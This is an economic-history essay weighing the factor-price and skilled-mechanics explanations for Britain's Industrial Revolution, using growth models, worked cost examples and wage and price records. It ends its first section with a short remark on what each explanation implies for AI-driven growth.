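# Factor prices or skilled mechanics: why industrialization began in Britain, and what each answer implies for AI

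## The two explanations and the facts they must explain

The Industrial Revolution was the period from about 1760 to 1830 when British manufacturers moved from hand tools to machinery, and ironmasters from charcoal to coal. Cotton spinning changed first and fastest. The new methods stayed largely in Britain for a long time, and the French, Germans and Belgians closed the gap only after 1850. The average Briton did not get much richer at first, because the population was growing at an unprecedented rate and because, as Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) point out in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, the industries that were advancing technically were still small in 1760. The period was a turning point because technical progress sped up and then continued.

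Economic historians broadly agree on this outline but disagree about why industrialization began in Britain. Robert Allen has argued most fully for the factor-price account, which holds that Britain mechanized first because its labour was expensive relative to capital and coal. Joel Mokyr, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda defend the skill-supply account, which holds that Britain mechanized first because it had more and better mechanics, meaning craftsmen such as millwrights, clockmakers, toolmakers and founders who could build, fit, repair and improve machinery.

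Six machines come up again and again in the argument:

- The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves perfected in the late 1760s, was a hand-driven wooden frame on which one woman could spin several threads at once.
- The water frame, Richard Arkwright's machine of 1769, drew out the cotton between metal rollers and ran on water power.
- The mule, which Samuel Crompton completed in 1779, joined rollers to a moving carriage and could spin fine yarn.
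- The steam engine began as Thomas Newcomen's mine pump of 1712; James Watt's later versions burned much less coal and could turn machinery.
- The coke-fired blast furnace smelted iron ore with coke, which is baked coal, in place of charcoal.
- The power loom, which Edmund Cartwright invented in the 1780s, wove cloth mechanically.

The dates fit together less neatly than the list suggests. Newcomen's engine was half a century old by 1760, while cotton weavers worked almost entirely by hand until the 1820s. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) cites an estimate that water supplied about 70 per cent of industrial power in 1800 and coal about 20 per cent, and that coal did not overtake water until around 1830. Growth was also uneven within England. The low-wage north industrialized, while the old, higher-wage textile districts of the south lost their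 industry and real wages there fell. An explanation for Britain as a whole must also account for this regional difference.

### Dear labour, or good mechanics

Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain "because it paid to invent it there". His argument is based on factor prices, the prices of labour, capital and energy used in production. He traces Britain's unusual prices to its success in trade. Cloth exports, and later a colonial empire, brought trade to London, which grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800. Employers had to compete for workers, so wages rose. Firewood had to come from further and further away, so Londoners switched to coal, and a large coal industry developed to supply them.

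An employer choosing a machine compares the wages it saves with the price of the machine and its fuel. That comparison favoured the machine in Britain, but in France or India, on Allen's reckoning, it mostly favoured hand spinning. The same comparison governed invention, because somebody had to pay the development cost, the one-off expense of turning an idea into a commercially workable machine. Allen (2010), a British Academy lecture with the same title as the book, argues that the ideas behind the machines were often banal and that the engineering was the hard part. Few people would finance years of engineering for a machine that few firms would want to use. Economists call invention that follows prices induced invention.

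Mokyr and his co-authors also start from the engineering, but they ask who was able to do it. In 1765 James Watt complained to his partner John Roebuck that the main hindrance in erecting engines was always the smith-work. Meisenzahl and Mokyr read this as a sign that such skilled work was generally scarce. They define competence as the workmanship needed to follow a design accurately and then to install, run, adapt and repair the result. Besides the few major inventors, they identify two larger groups, "tweakers" and "implementers". Tweakers debugged inventions and fitted them to new uses, while implementers built the equipment and kept it running, though in practice many people did both.

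Together these were the most skilled 3 to 5 per cent of the labour force, tens of thousands of people, most of whom do not appear in the records. Meisenzahl and Mokyr think Britain's comparative advantage lay more in these workers than in its famous inventors. Chlorine bleaching and the continuous paper-making machine were French inventions but were first applied in Britain. Meanwhile, large numbers of British mechanics went abroad, although the law forbade it until 1824.

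The most direct challenge to Allen came later, from a statistical comparison of English counties by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023). It found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skill high, and that literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. The three had already argued in 2014 that the high British wage was misleading, because English labourers produced more than French ones. On their account, French labour was no cheaper in unit labour cost, the wage divided by what the worker produces. If they are right, the incentive at the centre of Allen's account was much weaker than he supposed.

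### Four questions that often run together

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions: why industrialization began in Britain, why it began in the later eighteenth century, why inventors produced these particular machines, and why other countries were slow to adopt them. An explanation can answer one of these questions well and another poorly.

Both accounts explain reasonably well why industrialization began in Britain, at least when Britain is compared with France. Mokyr, who has long stressed the cultural effects of the Enlightenment, accepts that they are not a sufficient explanation, because much of Europe took part in the Enlightenment and only Britain had an Industrial Revolution at the end of it. He therefore adds a specifically British factor, the country's skilled mechanics. Allen's account has more difficulty with the Netherlands. Labourers in Amsterdam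 also earned well, and more Dutch adults than English ones could sign their names in 1800. To explain why the two countries diverged, his account has to rely heavily on cheap fuel on the British coalfields and the large mining industry that went with it.

Neither explanation accounts as well for why industrialization began when it did. Wages were also high after the Black Death in the fourteenth century, but no wave of machinery followed. Allen replies that the eighteenth century had cities, schooling and a few scientific discoveries that the Middle Ages lacked. The most important was that the atmosphere has weight, because Newcomen's engine depends on it. In a review of Allen's book, Griffin (2010) observed that this complicates the simple story about wages and coal, but didn't think it made the book worse.

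The jenny makes the timing even harder to explain. In *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2010) used Allen's own wage and price data to calculate that the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. A shortage of mechanics cannot easily explain the delay, since Kelly and his co-authors themselves describe the jenny as something any competent carpenter could build. They emphasize a contingent accumulation of skill over centuries, which is plausible but does not explain why industrialization began when it did. Crafts (2014) concluded that Britain's lead is much easier to explain than the timing of the acceleration, and that still seems fair.

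Allen's explanation is stronger on why inventors developed these particular machines. The jenny and the water frame saved labour, while the coke furnace and the Newcomen engine used a lot of coal, as we would expect from inventors responding to British prices. Meisenzahl and Mokyr allow that high wages may have pushed invention in a labour-saving direction, but they deny that wages explain how much invention there was in total. The distinction matters because prices can influence which input an inventor tries to save without making anyone better at inventing.

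Each side cites its own example of a French failure to explain slow adoption abroad. By the late 1780s England had over 20,000 jennies and France about 900, even though the French government had obtained one in 1771 and had demonstration models made. In a summary of his argument for VoxEU, an economics website, Allen adds the case of an ironworks in Burgundy that the French state sponsored in the 1780s. It lost money because French coal was too expensive, even though it had four coke furnaces, adequate ore, ample capital and experienced English engineers.

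Steel was the opposite case. Benjamin Huntsman, a clockmaker, worked out in 1740 how to make high-quality steel in clay crucibles, and his rivals in Sheffield soon copied him. French governments paid for repeated attempts to make the same steel, but Kelly and colleagues report that the French still could not make it to a consistent standard. They attribute this to tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, in this case about managing a furnace with a particular local coal. I would not draw a general rule from either episode, but they do suggest that the obstacle could differ between industries, and that a single answer for all six machines may be too much to ask.

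### What each side grants the other

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, because Allen also thinks industrialization required skill, which he traces back to prosperity. He holds that a commercial, high-wage economy created demand for literacy, numeracy and trade skills and gave parents the money to pay for schooling and apprenticeship. *Why the industrial revolution was British* (Allen 2011) makes this part of the formal case, arguing that high wages raised both the demand for technology and its supply. Allen also notes that Arkwright hired clockmakers over a five-year period to design the gearing of the water frame, and he explains the size of the British watch industry by the number of people who could afford a watch.

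Kelly and his co-authors regard coal as vital as a source of heat. They argue that it mattered little as a source of power for early textile machinery, which needed little power and got it mostly from water. Smiths had used coal in their forges since the Middle Ages, and over the centuries cheap heat allowed Britain to build up a range of metal trades that no other country could match: watch parts in Lancashire, locks, guns and buttons in Birmingham, files and edge tools in Sheffield. Those trades trained the people who later built the machines, so cheap coal is an early cause in the skill-supply account as well.

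Both sides accept that Britain had cheap coal, good mechanics and some labourers on high money wages. They disagree about which input was scarce. On Allen's account, labour was scarce in Britain, and its price gave people a reason to build machines. Countries with cheap labour lacked that reason, and more mechanics would not have supplied it. On the skill-supply account, mechanics were scarce nearly everywhere, though less so in Britain, and a few more of them would have brought more mechanization. The wage evidence distinguishes the two accounts most sharply. Allen expects skill to grow out of high wages, whereas Kelly and his co-authors find it concentrated in English counties where wages were low.

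### Inventing a machine, perfecting it and adopting it

Part of the remaining confusion arises because Allen and Mokyr define "macro-invention" differently. Crafts divides the life of a new technology into an idea, then costly development, then a long run of small improvements. Allen uses "macro-invention" for the idea and its development together, and says that it responds to prices. Mokyr uses the term for the idea alone, and says that it responds to prices weakly if at all. Given these definitions, the two claims hardly conflict. Crafts concludes that the real disagreement is about what determined whether an idea was developed into a working, profitable machine.

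Adoption is another separate decision, made by the mill or mine owner rather than the inventor. Expected adoption affects development, because an inventor's backers have to guess how many buyers there will be. But a machine can work well for years and still be unprofitable in a given place, or seem profitable on paper where no one can keep it running.

According to an eighteenth-century engineer whom Kelly and colleagues quote, Newcomen could not get the valves and pump parts of his steam engine right until workmen near Birmingham helped him, about 1712. Allen explains the engine by its market, since British coal mines needed draining and had waste coal to burn that nobody would buy. Watt had an experimental engine in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly. He made real progress only after he moved to Matthew Boulton's Birmingham works in 1774 and the ironmaster John Wilkinson could bore cylinders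 accurately for him. Pumping engines improved over generations, from burning about 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 to about 3 pounds in 1847. By then, Allen argues, the price of coal no longer decided whether an engine was worth having. He calls this the tipping point, when a technology that had suited only British prices became profitable abroad.

Suppose that Europe had had twice as many good mechanics in 1750. If mechanics were the scarce input, working engines and spinning machines would have come sooner and spread faster. If prices set the limit, most of the extra mechanics would have gone on making clocks and locks, because nobody could have made money from the machines they were able to build. Even then, they might have made the machines profitable sooner, since patient improvement eventually did so outside Britain. AI makes this a practical question. An AI system that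 can do skilled work can run in as many copies as computing power allows, so the supply of that skill could grow far faster than it could through apprenticeship. Some people expect a takeoff to follow, meaning a rapid acceleration of technical progress or economic growth driven by AI. That expectation is much more reasonable if progress is now limited by skill than if it is limited by what is profitable to build.

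## How prices and skills enter the decision to invent a machine

### Choosing among known techniques

A manufacturer can usually make the same thing in several ways, some of which take more labour and others more equipment or fuel. The best choice depends on what each input costs, so two manufacturers who know the same methods but face different prices may sensibly choose different ones. In his summary for VoxEU, Allen gives the example of kilns. Chinese builders led the hot air through one chamber after another, so that little heat was left when the air reached the chimney. English builders let much more heat escape, because coal was so cheap in England that an efficient kiln would have cost more than the fuel it saved.

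The same reasoning applies to labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a length of cloth takes ten days' work and 10 pence of equipment by hand, or five days' work and 40 pence of equipment with a machine. At a daily wage of 8 pence, the hand method costs 90 pence and the machine method costs 80. At a daily wage of 4 pence, the hand method costs 50 pence and the machine method costs 60. The two methods cost the same at a daily wage of 6 pence.

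The theory of induced invention holds that prices also influence which new methods people look for. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that economizes on the input that has become expensive (quoted in Acemoglu 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*). In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to the nineteenth-century United States. Labour was more expensive and harder to find there than in Britain, so manufacturers had more reason to replace workers with machines, and Habakkuk thought this made American technology advance faster. Mark Elvin made the converse argument about China, where workers in the fourteenth century spun hemp on a sophisticated wheel. Later generations abandoned the wheel and never used it for cotton, largely, he thought, because labour was so cheap.

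Allen sees eighteenth-century Britain as an earlier case of what Habakkuk described in America. *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, a post by the pseudonymous economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus, traces a well-known difficulty with the American case to Peter Temin. High American wages encouraged replacing workers with machines, but high interest rates discouraged it, because machines tie up capital. Allen's version avoids this particular problem because he argues that capital and energy were both cheaper in England than in France.

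### How using a machine improves it

High wages can explain why a manufacturer chooses a particular machine from those already available. It is less obvious why high wages would speed up technological progress, since choosing a known machine is not progress. Allen builds on an answer Paul David gave in 1975, that people mostly improve the techniques they already use. A mill owner who runs spinning machines learns a lot about those machines but little about spinning wheels.

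Crafts redraws the diagram that David used. Each technique is a point, with the capital needed per unit of output on one axis and the labour on the other. Experience with a technique moves its point in a straight line towards the origin, so the technique needs less of both inputs in the same proportion. David calls this local learning. *Precocious Albion*, by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, explains that the model also assumes faster learning with mechanized techniques. The high-wage economy chooses those techniques and therefore progresses faster.

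In the cloth example, suppose experience cuts both of the machine's inputs by a fifth, to four days' work and 32 pence of equipment. Where the wage is 4 pence a day, cloth now costs 48 pence by machine and 50 pence by hand. If the hand method has not improved in the meantime, the low-wage manufacturer buys the machine, even though wages have not changed.

Allen starts with development cost, because someone has to develop the early machine before anyone can buy it. Once someone in a high-wage country has paid for that, local learning improves the machine until it reaches Allen's tipping point.

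How soon the machine spreads depends on which inputs later improvements save. David assumed that they save all inputs equally, but Crafts points out that David had technical reasons for wanting this to be true and offered little evidence for it. Allen's own cases are mixed. Coke smelting seems to fit the assumption, but improvements in cotton machinery continued to save labour in particular, and improvements in the steam engine saved coal. In the cloth example, an improvement that cut the machine's labour by a fifth and left the equipment cost unchanged would lower the machine method's cost in the low-wage country only to 56 pence, which is still too expensive. Fuel-saving improvements, by contrast, help most where fuel is expensive, so the steam engine should have become attractive to foreigners faster than the cotton machines did, if there had been no other obstacles.

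### Why save labour in particular?

Mokyr's main theoretical objection to Allen goes back to W. E. G. Salter's 1960 criticism of Hicks. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, and a pound saved on coal is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. A high wage therefore does not by itself give the firm a reason to look for labour-saving methods rather than others.

This argument is correct, and it would be decisive if inventors could search for every kind of improvement equally easily. In David's model, however, they mostly work near the technique already in use, which prices have helped determine. The size of each cost also matters. If wages make up most of the cost of yarn, halving the labour saves more than halving any other input. A defender of induced invention still has to assume that halving the labour is not much harder, which can't be established from prices alone.

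Mokyr also cites Christine MacLeod's finding that even at the end of the eighteenth century, only 21 per cent of patented inventions could count as attempts to save labour. I think this damages the factor-price explanation less than it seems to. Crafts observes that in David's model, the many small improvements to a labour-saving machine may save every input equally, so that the industry ends up using much less labour even if no patent mentions it. Pseudoerasmus adds that wanting to make more yarn faster is much the same as wanting more labour, at least in a trade where output grew in proportion to the number of workers.

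Other inventions are harder to explain this way. Kelly and colleagues list the marine chronometer, Josiah Wedgwood's coloured jasper pottery, chlorine bleaching and gaslight, which were new or much better products and did not obviously save one input at the expense of another. They also note that steam engines often replaced water wheels or horses, which is one kind of capital replacing another. Some machines also appeared without expensive labour. Italian manufacturers had mechanized silk-throwing, the silk trade's equivalent of spinning, before 1700, and Pseudoerasmus doubts that this required a high-wage economy. Allen (2010) maintains that the incentives he describes applied to every industry, not only the famous ones. That seems too strong, though his account could still be right about cotton even if it doesn't explain the chronometer.

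A more basic objection is that British labour may not have been expensive relative to what it produced. If an English worker earns 50% more than a French one but also produces 50% more, a machine that does the same work saves no more money in England. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly and colleagues quote the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who said of French labour in 1790 that it is "generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest". They argue that Allen implicitly treats workers in high-wage and low-wage economies as equally productive. In their view, high British wages were a symptom of higher productivity, and whatever made British workers more productive, including better food and training, also made them better at using new techniques.

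They support this with their own model, which covers adoption but not invention. England and France share the same body of scientific knowledge, which grows steadily. How fast a country adopts that knowledge depends on how far behind it is and how capable its ordinary workers are. Parents spend a fixed share of their income on feeding and teaching their children, so a poor country may stay poor because its workers are too badly fed and trained to absorb the knowledge. English workers start with slightly more to spend because, in the model, the Poor Law gives them some of the landlords' money. As knowledge accumulates, England's progress becomes self-sustaining and it jumps ahead, while France stays where it was for some time.

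Under either theory, the high-wage country would mechanize first and the low-wage country would follow after a long delay. Historians therefore cannot tell from the order of events whether wages caused mechanization, and they need more detailed evidence about costs and skill.

### When scarce labour encourages invention

Even if British labour was expensive, economists have no general reason to expect that this led to more invention. In their most common growth models, scarce labour discourages invention because there are fewer workers to use each new technique, and high wages cut the profits of the firms that might buy it. Acemoglu worked out the conditions under which scarce labour encourages or discourages invention.

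Scarce labour encourages progress if a new technology lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output that one more worker produces, and discourages progress if the technology raises it. Acemoglu calls the first kind of technology strongly labour-saving and the second strongly labour-complementary.

The reasoning is short enough to give in full for a single technology. Let L be the amount of labour available and θ the level of technology. Let G(L, θ) be output with all other inputs held fixed, and C(θ) the cost of creating that technology. In Acemoglu's main case one supplier develops the technology, sells it to many firms, and chooses θ to make G(L, θ) − C(θ) as large as possible. The supplier goes on improving it until the last improvement adds as much as it costs:

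G_θ(L, θ) = C′(θ)

The subscript means the change in G from a small increase in θ. To find how the chosen technology θ* responds to the supply of labour, differentiate that equation:

dθ*/dL = G_θL / (C″ − G_θθ)

The denominator is positive because Acemoglu assumes that each further improvement costs more than the last without bringing a larger benefit. So the sign depends only on G_θL, the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour. If that effect is negative, less labour means more technology.

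Labor scarcity always discourages technological progress if production follows the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists use most often. In this form, G = H(θ)L^α, where H rises with θ and α lies between 0 and 1, so G_θL = αH′(θ)L^(α−1) is positive. Better technology multiplies what every worker produces, so it is worth more to a supplier when there are more workers.

Labour scarcity tends to encourage technological progress when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Acemoglu gives a numerical example in which technology shifts tasks from workers to capital, and the chosen level of technology is θ* = 1 − L^(1/3), where L is the amount of labour employed. With a labour supply of 1/64, θ* is 3/4 and the wage is 4. If the government then imposes a minimum wage of 5, employment falls to 1/125, about half its previous level, and θ* rises to 4/5. Production is more mechanized, but whether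 total output rises depends on the model's other parameters.

Scarce labour can advance technology only if something was holding it back, a further requirement that discussions of Habakkuk tend to leave out. For example, inventors may be unable to collect the full value of their inventions, or knowledge may pass freely from one firm to another. Both conditions seem realistic for eighteenth-century Britain. If firms instead competed freely, chose their own techniques and learned nothing from one another, American firms might still have used more machines than British ones, but this would not be an advance. If the same machines would have raised Britain's output by more than they cost, British firms would already have bought them.

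Acemoglu thinks the technology of the Industrial Revolution may well have been strongly labour-saving, but he calls this an open empirical question whose answer could differ between periods and industries. One indication comes from Allen's 2009 model of British growth, which roughly reproduces the stagnant wages and rising profits of the period. Crafts reports that Allen assumed that new technology multiplied the effective amount of labour and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was low, at 0.2. This elasticity measures how easily firms replace one input with the other.

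With technology of this kind and constant returns to capital and labour together, Acemoglu's condition holds if labour's income divided by capital's income is below (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0.2, the limit is 4, so the condition would have failed only if labour's income was at least four times capital's. That favours Allen, but 0.2 is an assumption that makes his model fit, not a direct measurement. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly and colleagues cite Nick von Tunzelmann's survey of the economy-wide figures, which found little sign that British technology saved labour on balance before 1830, except briefly during the Napoleonic Wars.

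Acemoglu shows that technology can be labour-saving in this sense even though wages eventually rose so much. Each new machine may lower the marginal product of labour when firms first install it, while the knowledge gained from building and using it raises output and wages later.

The argument applies to mechanics as well as to spinners and labourers. A spinning machine replaces spinners, but mechanics have to build and maintain it, so it makes them more valuable. A shortage of spinners could therefore encourage its invention, while a shortage of mechanics could discourage it. In much of their disagreement, Allen and Mokyr are talking about different workers, so both could be right. However, Acemoglu mentions that some early machines also replaced skilled artisans. A shortage of those artisans would have been another reason to invent.

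### How cheaper transport could produce mechanics

Kelly and colleagues use a specific-factors model, in which some inputs are useful in only one industry, to explain why some places had more mechanics. In the model, England has two regions, North and South, and two industries, farming and manufacturing. Fertile land is useful only for farming and skilled artisans only for manufacturing, while unskilled workers can do either. The North has poorer soil and more artisans.

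Unskilled workers move between farming and manufacturing until both pay the same wage. Where the soil is poor, an extra farm worker adds little to the harvest, so the wage is low. When transport gets cheaper, grain from the South reaches northern markets, the price of food there falls relative to manufactures, and northern farmers want fewer workers. The workers they no longer need go into manufacturing. The unskilled wage, measured in manufactured goods, falls further, and the output of manufactures rises.

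The artisans gain because they keep what remains of the value of manufactures after paying the unskilled workers. For example, a master with ten helpers whose workshop brings in 100 pence a day after materials would keep 20 pence if he paid each helper 8 pence, and 40 if he paid each 6. The higher income gives him more money to train his sons and more reason to do so. Over a generation or two the number of artisans in the North grows, and they make its manufacturing more productive. The South loses its manufacturing and specializes in farming.

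Transport did become much cheaper. Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that road freight charges fell by about 40 per cent between 1750 and 1820, and canal builders added about 2,600 miles of waterway to the 1,400 miles of navigable river England had in 1760. Coastal shipping also grew quickly.

The model shows how an early lead in skill could grow, and in one version a region passes quite suddenly from low skill to high. But the model assumes that the North starts with more artisans. The paper explains that lead from history, chiefly by the metal trades that grew up around cheap coal. It also accepts that much of the manufacturing in poor farming districts was of nails and coarse cloth, which taught people little that would help them build a machine, so cheap transport and bad soil were plainly not enough by themselves to create the lead.

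Kelly and colleagues argue that low wages draw manufacturing into a region and leave more money for artisans, while Allen argues that low wages remove the reason to mechanize. Both could be right if these effects came at different times. Low wages might have brought the cotton trade to Lancashire, and the trade might then have grown until spinners became hard to find.

Pseudoerasmus suggests why this could have happened even while labour was plentiful in England as a whole. Merchants delivered raw cotton to spinners' homes and later collected the yarn. To get more yarn, they had to visit more households, often further away, and workers did not move easily between provinces. Labour could therefore be scarce for a Lancashire cotton merchant while it was abundant elsewhere, and the wage alone would understate what more yarn cost him.

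### Putting prices and skill into one condition

The blog The Roots of Progress compares innovation to a product with a supply and a demand. In one scene, an emperor turns down an invention because it would occupy his best craftsmen for years and use up iron and fuel, only to save labour he has in abundance. Pseudoerasmus likewise reconciles the two accounts by using Mokyr's to explain supply and Allen's to explain demand. This is a good start, but we need a rule that includes both to tell how much of one can make up for a lack of the other.

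Crafts comes closest to one when he writes that the decision to pay for development should depend on the number of potential adopters and on whether adoption would be profitable for them. The condition below turns that into arithmetic. It is a deliberate simplification, and none of these authors states it in this form. A machine is invented if

users × (wage × days saved − yearly machine cost) > development cost

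The term in brackets is one user's gain in a year. "Days saved" means the days of work that the user no longer has to pay for. If a spinner spent the equivalent of 150 full days a year at the wheel, and a machine triples what she produces in a day, she can make the same amount of yarn in 50 days, which saves 100 days.

The yearly machine cost is the user cost of capital (interest, wear and upkeep) plus any fuel. Prices therefore determine the size of the bracket, and cheap coal helps by lowering the machine cost. Good mechanics lower the development cost because they need fewer attempts to get a machine working. They also lower the machine cost because they build machines more cheaply and those machines break down less.

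In an invented case, a machine saves each of 1,000 users 100 days a year and costs each of them 400 pence a year. Developing it costs 240,000 pence (£1,000), and only the first year's gains count.

| Daily wage | Wages saved per user | Gain per user | Gain for all users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pence | 800 pence | 400 pence | 400,000 pence | Invented |
| 5 pence | 500 pence | 100 pence | 100,000 pence | Invented only if skill cuts development cost below 100,000 pence |
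| 4 pence | 400 pence | nil | nil | Not invented, however low the development cost |

With these numbers, developing the machine pays off at any wage above 6.4 pence. But if poor workmanship raised the development cost to 500,000 pence, even a wage of 8 pence would be too low to recover it. At 5 pence, the machine is worth developing only if skill cuts the development cost by more than half. At 4 pence the users gain nothing, so even a mechanic who could develop the machine for almost no money would have no customers.

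Making the machine itself cheaper could create a gain for users. If better workmanship cut its yearly cost from 400 pence to 150, each user would gain 250 pence even at a wage of 4 pence, and the total gain of 250,000 pence would just cover the original development cost. Skilled work done by AI would likewise affect both the machine's yearly cost and its development cost, but lowering the development cost alone would not help where users gain nothing from the machine.

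A large number of users can also make up for a low wage. At a wage of 5 pence, more than 2,400 users would be enough to make the machine worth inventing. Pseudoerasmus complains that critics of Allen's wage figures neglect this. The wage gap that Allen's theory needs depends on the size of the British and French markets, so a smaller gap than he estimated might or might not be enough.

The unit labour cost objection is that a machine may save more days of work where daily wages are lower. Suppose French spinners earn 5 pence a day and English spinners earn 8, but the French need 160 days for work that takes the English 100. A machine that replaces this work saves 800 pence in wages in either country, so the incentive to invent it is the same. Comparing daily wages on the assumption that the work takes equal time in both countries would wrongly suggest a stronger incentive in England.

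Counting only one year of gains understates the inventor's return. Over three years the gain at a wage of 5 pence comes to 300,000 pence, ignoring interest, which is enough to pay for development without any extra skill. At 4 pence the gain is zero no matter how many years are counted. The condition also overstates the inventor's return by counting everything the users gain as his. If he could collect only half, he would get 200,000 pence in the first year at a wage of 8 pence and would not cover his costs. The condition also leaves out new products such as the chronometer.

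Prices and skill are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Much of a machine's price is the pay of the people who built it, and Kelly and colleagues report that highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper in England than in France. If an English machine cost less because mechanics were plentiful, Allen would count that as evidence of favourable prices in his calculations, while Kelly and colleagues would count it as evidence of skill in theirs.

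## Wage and price records: was British labour dear and energy cheap?

Allen's account depends on British labour having been expensive for employers compared with machines and fuel, whatever standard of living those wages bought. Historians know much more about how well workers lived, because most of those who first collected wage records wanted to find out whether industrialization had helped or harmed the working class. Much of the argument over British wages is therefore about living standards, and its findings may not tell us anything about the incentive to build machines.

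### How many baskets a wage could buy

In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, Allen (2013) compares countries by the welfare ratio, a worker's yearly earnings divided by the cost of keeping a family at a fixed standard of living. For most places, he multiplies a man's daily wage by 250 working days and divides the result by the yearly cost of supporting four people, plus 5 per cent for rent. A ratio of 1 means the man earns just enough to keep his family at that standard.

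Allen's "bare bones" basket allows each person 2,100 calories a day, most of them from the cheapest local grain. In England that meant 170 kilograms of oatmeal a year, with 20 kilograms of peas or beans, 5 of meat and 3 of butter or oil. The basket also includes three metres of cloth, some soap, candles and lamp oil, and a little fuel. Allen uses it because most people outside north-western Europe could not afford the bread, beef and beer in his earlier "respectability" basket.

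Allen illustrates the measure with a gardener in Ealing, west of London, whose household budget appeared in Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor. The gardener earned £37 12s a year, spent £15 of it on wheat bread and complained that he could not make ends meet. Bread cost him about 2 pence per thousand calories, meat and cheese 3 and sugar 5, while oatmeal cost less than a penny. Allen reckons that the bare-bones basket would have cost the family about £10 a year, so the gardener, though poor by English standards, earned roughly four times subsistence and was well off by the standards of Florence or Delhi.

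For building labourers between 1700 and 1760, Allen's ratios are approximately these:

| Place | Earnings as a multiple of bare subsistence |
|---|---|
| London | 3 |
| Rest of southern England | 2 |
| Northern England | 1.5 |
| Northern Italy | 1 |

Amsterdam was a high-wage city like London. Labourers in Florence and Vienna had earned well in the fifteenth century, but by the eighteenth they earned only subsistence or less, about the same as labourers in Beijing and Delhi. Wages in the rest of England later caught up with London's, and by 1820 building labourers throughout the country earned about two and a half times subsistence.

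The cotton mills were built mainly in the north, where labourers earned, by this measure, half as much as in London and 50 percent more than in Italy. The gap with Italy was therefore much smaller than the London figure suggests.

Critics have disputed what belongs in the basket. Jane Humphries, a historian of working-class families, pointed out that Allen's earlier versions contained too little food. He had allowed a man 1,940 calories a day and counted a family of four as three men, or 1,455 calories a head. Allen accepted this and raised the figure to 2,100. This made subsistence more expensive in every country, so the international comparison barely changed.

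López Losa and Piquero Zarauz raised a harder problem. Spain is too dry for oats, and when they priced wheat bread in both London and Madrid, England's wage lead shrank sharply. Allen replies in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) that wheat bread was not subsistence in a country where people could live on oatmeal. He says English labourers had moved from oats to white bread because they had grown richer.

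Allen has the stronger argument about living standards. But whether workers spent their wages on oatmeal or white bread did not affect how much an employer could save by using a machine. To judge that saving, we need to compare wages with the cost of equipment and fuel.

### Wages compared with machines and coal

Allen also compares wages with the user cost of capital, which he estimates from the prices of materials, the pay of building workers, interest and depreciation. In his 2009 book and 2010 lecture, he divides the daily wage in southern England, Strasbourg and Vienna by this cost. The ratio was similar in all three places in the early seventeenth century. It then rose in England but not on the continent, so by the time of the spinning jenny an English employer had more to gain from labour-saving equipment.

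Vincent Geloso has questioned the Strasbourg figures, noting that wages there between 1702 and 1764 look low compared with those in similar towns, perhaps because workers also received food. Allen thinks this is a perceptive point but finds that correcting for it raises the Strasbourg ratio only slightly, because building workers make the machines and put up the mills, so a higher wage also makes the equipment more expensive.

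For energy, Allen divides a labourer's daily wage by the price of a fixed amount of heat. This ratio was much higher in Newcastle, next to the northern coal mines, than in the other European and Asian cities he compared. Coal there was exceptionally cheap, though wages were not exceptionally high. Transport made coal much more expensive further away. The Ealing gardener paid 18 pence a bushel, at least half a day's earnings.

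The highest wages and the cheapest coal were therefore at opposite ends of the country, and an average for "Britain" combines prices that few employers faced together. This matters little for explaining Newcomen's engine, which worked at the mines. It matters more for explaining cotton, because the early mills ran on water and paid northern wages.

### What London builders earned

Most of what historians know about London wages in this period comes from building accounts. In the early 1930s Elizabeth Gilboy copied day rates from the archives of Westminster Abbey, Greenwich Hospital and the county courts, and Leonard Schwarz and Jeremy Boulton later extended her work. In *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, Judy Stephenson (2016) re-examined the building sites behind these accounts and found that by the later seventeenth century the institutions had stopped hiring workers directly and used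 contractors instead, some of them very rich. The "wages" in the accounts were the rates that these contractors charged.

A contractor had to pay for foremen, surveyors and separate yards as well as his men's wages. At Westminster and Greenwich he typically waited 15 to 30 months for his money, while he owed wages every week. The client at Greenwich also cut the mason Edward Strong's bills for day work by an average of 15 per cent. Stephenson concluded that workers received 20 to 30 per cent less than historians had thought, which would put London wages below Amsterdam's and only a little above those in other north-western European cities until 1780.

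Allen (2017), in *Real Wages Once More*, replied to Stephenson largely from her own best evidence, the pay records of William Kempster, a mason who contracted for work at St Paul's Cathedral. In 1700 and 1701 Kempster most often paid his masons either 24 or 30 pence a day. Allen identifies the men on 30 pence as masters, who could plan work as well as do it, and those on 24 as journeymen. The Greenwich rate in his own series was also 30 pence, so he argues that the series does not overstate masters' pay. Averaging the two grades, he accepts that his wage figures should be reduced by about 8 per cent for craftsmen and, by similar reasoning, about 17 per cent for labourers. Kempster's records imply a slightly larger reduction for craftsmen, since the average payment to a mason was 27 pence, 10 per cent below the Greenwich rate.

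Allen also doubts that contractors needed to profit from wages. Builders' price books included instructions to add a surcharge, often about 20 per cent, to the whole cost of labour and materials. Gregory King, who estimated the value of English buildings in 1688, put labour at a sixth of the cost. On a job costing £100, underpaying the men by a third would bring in less than £6, while the surcharge would bring in £20. This makes a general gap of 30 per cent less likely, though it doesn't rule one out, since a contractor could do both.

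Allen also argues that Kempster's day rates were unusual, because most builders worked by the piece and could earn more than the day wage by working harder. To estimate how much more, he uses the naval dockyards, where labourers on piece rates earned 37 per cent more than those on day rates between 1805 and 1811. Those were wartime years a century after Kempster, so the figure is a weak guide to London in 1700.

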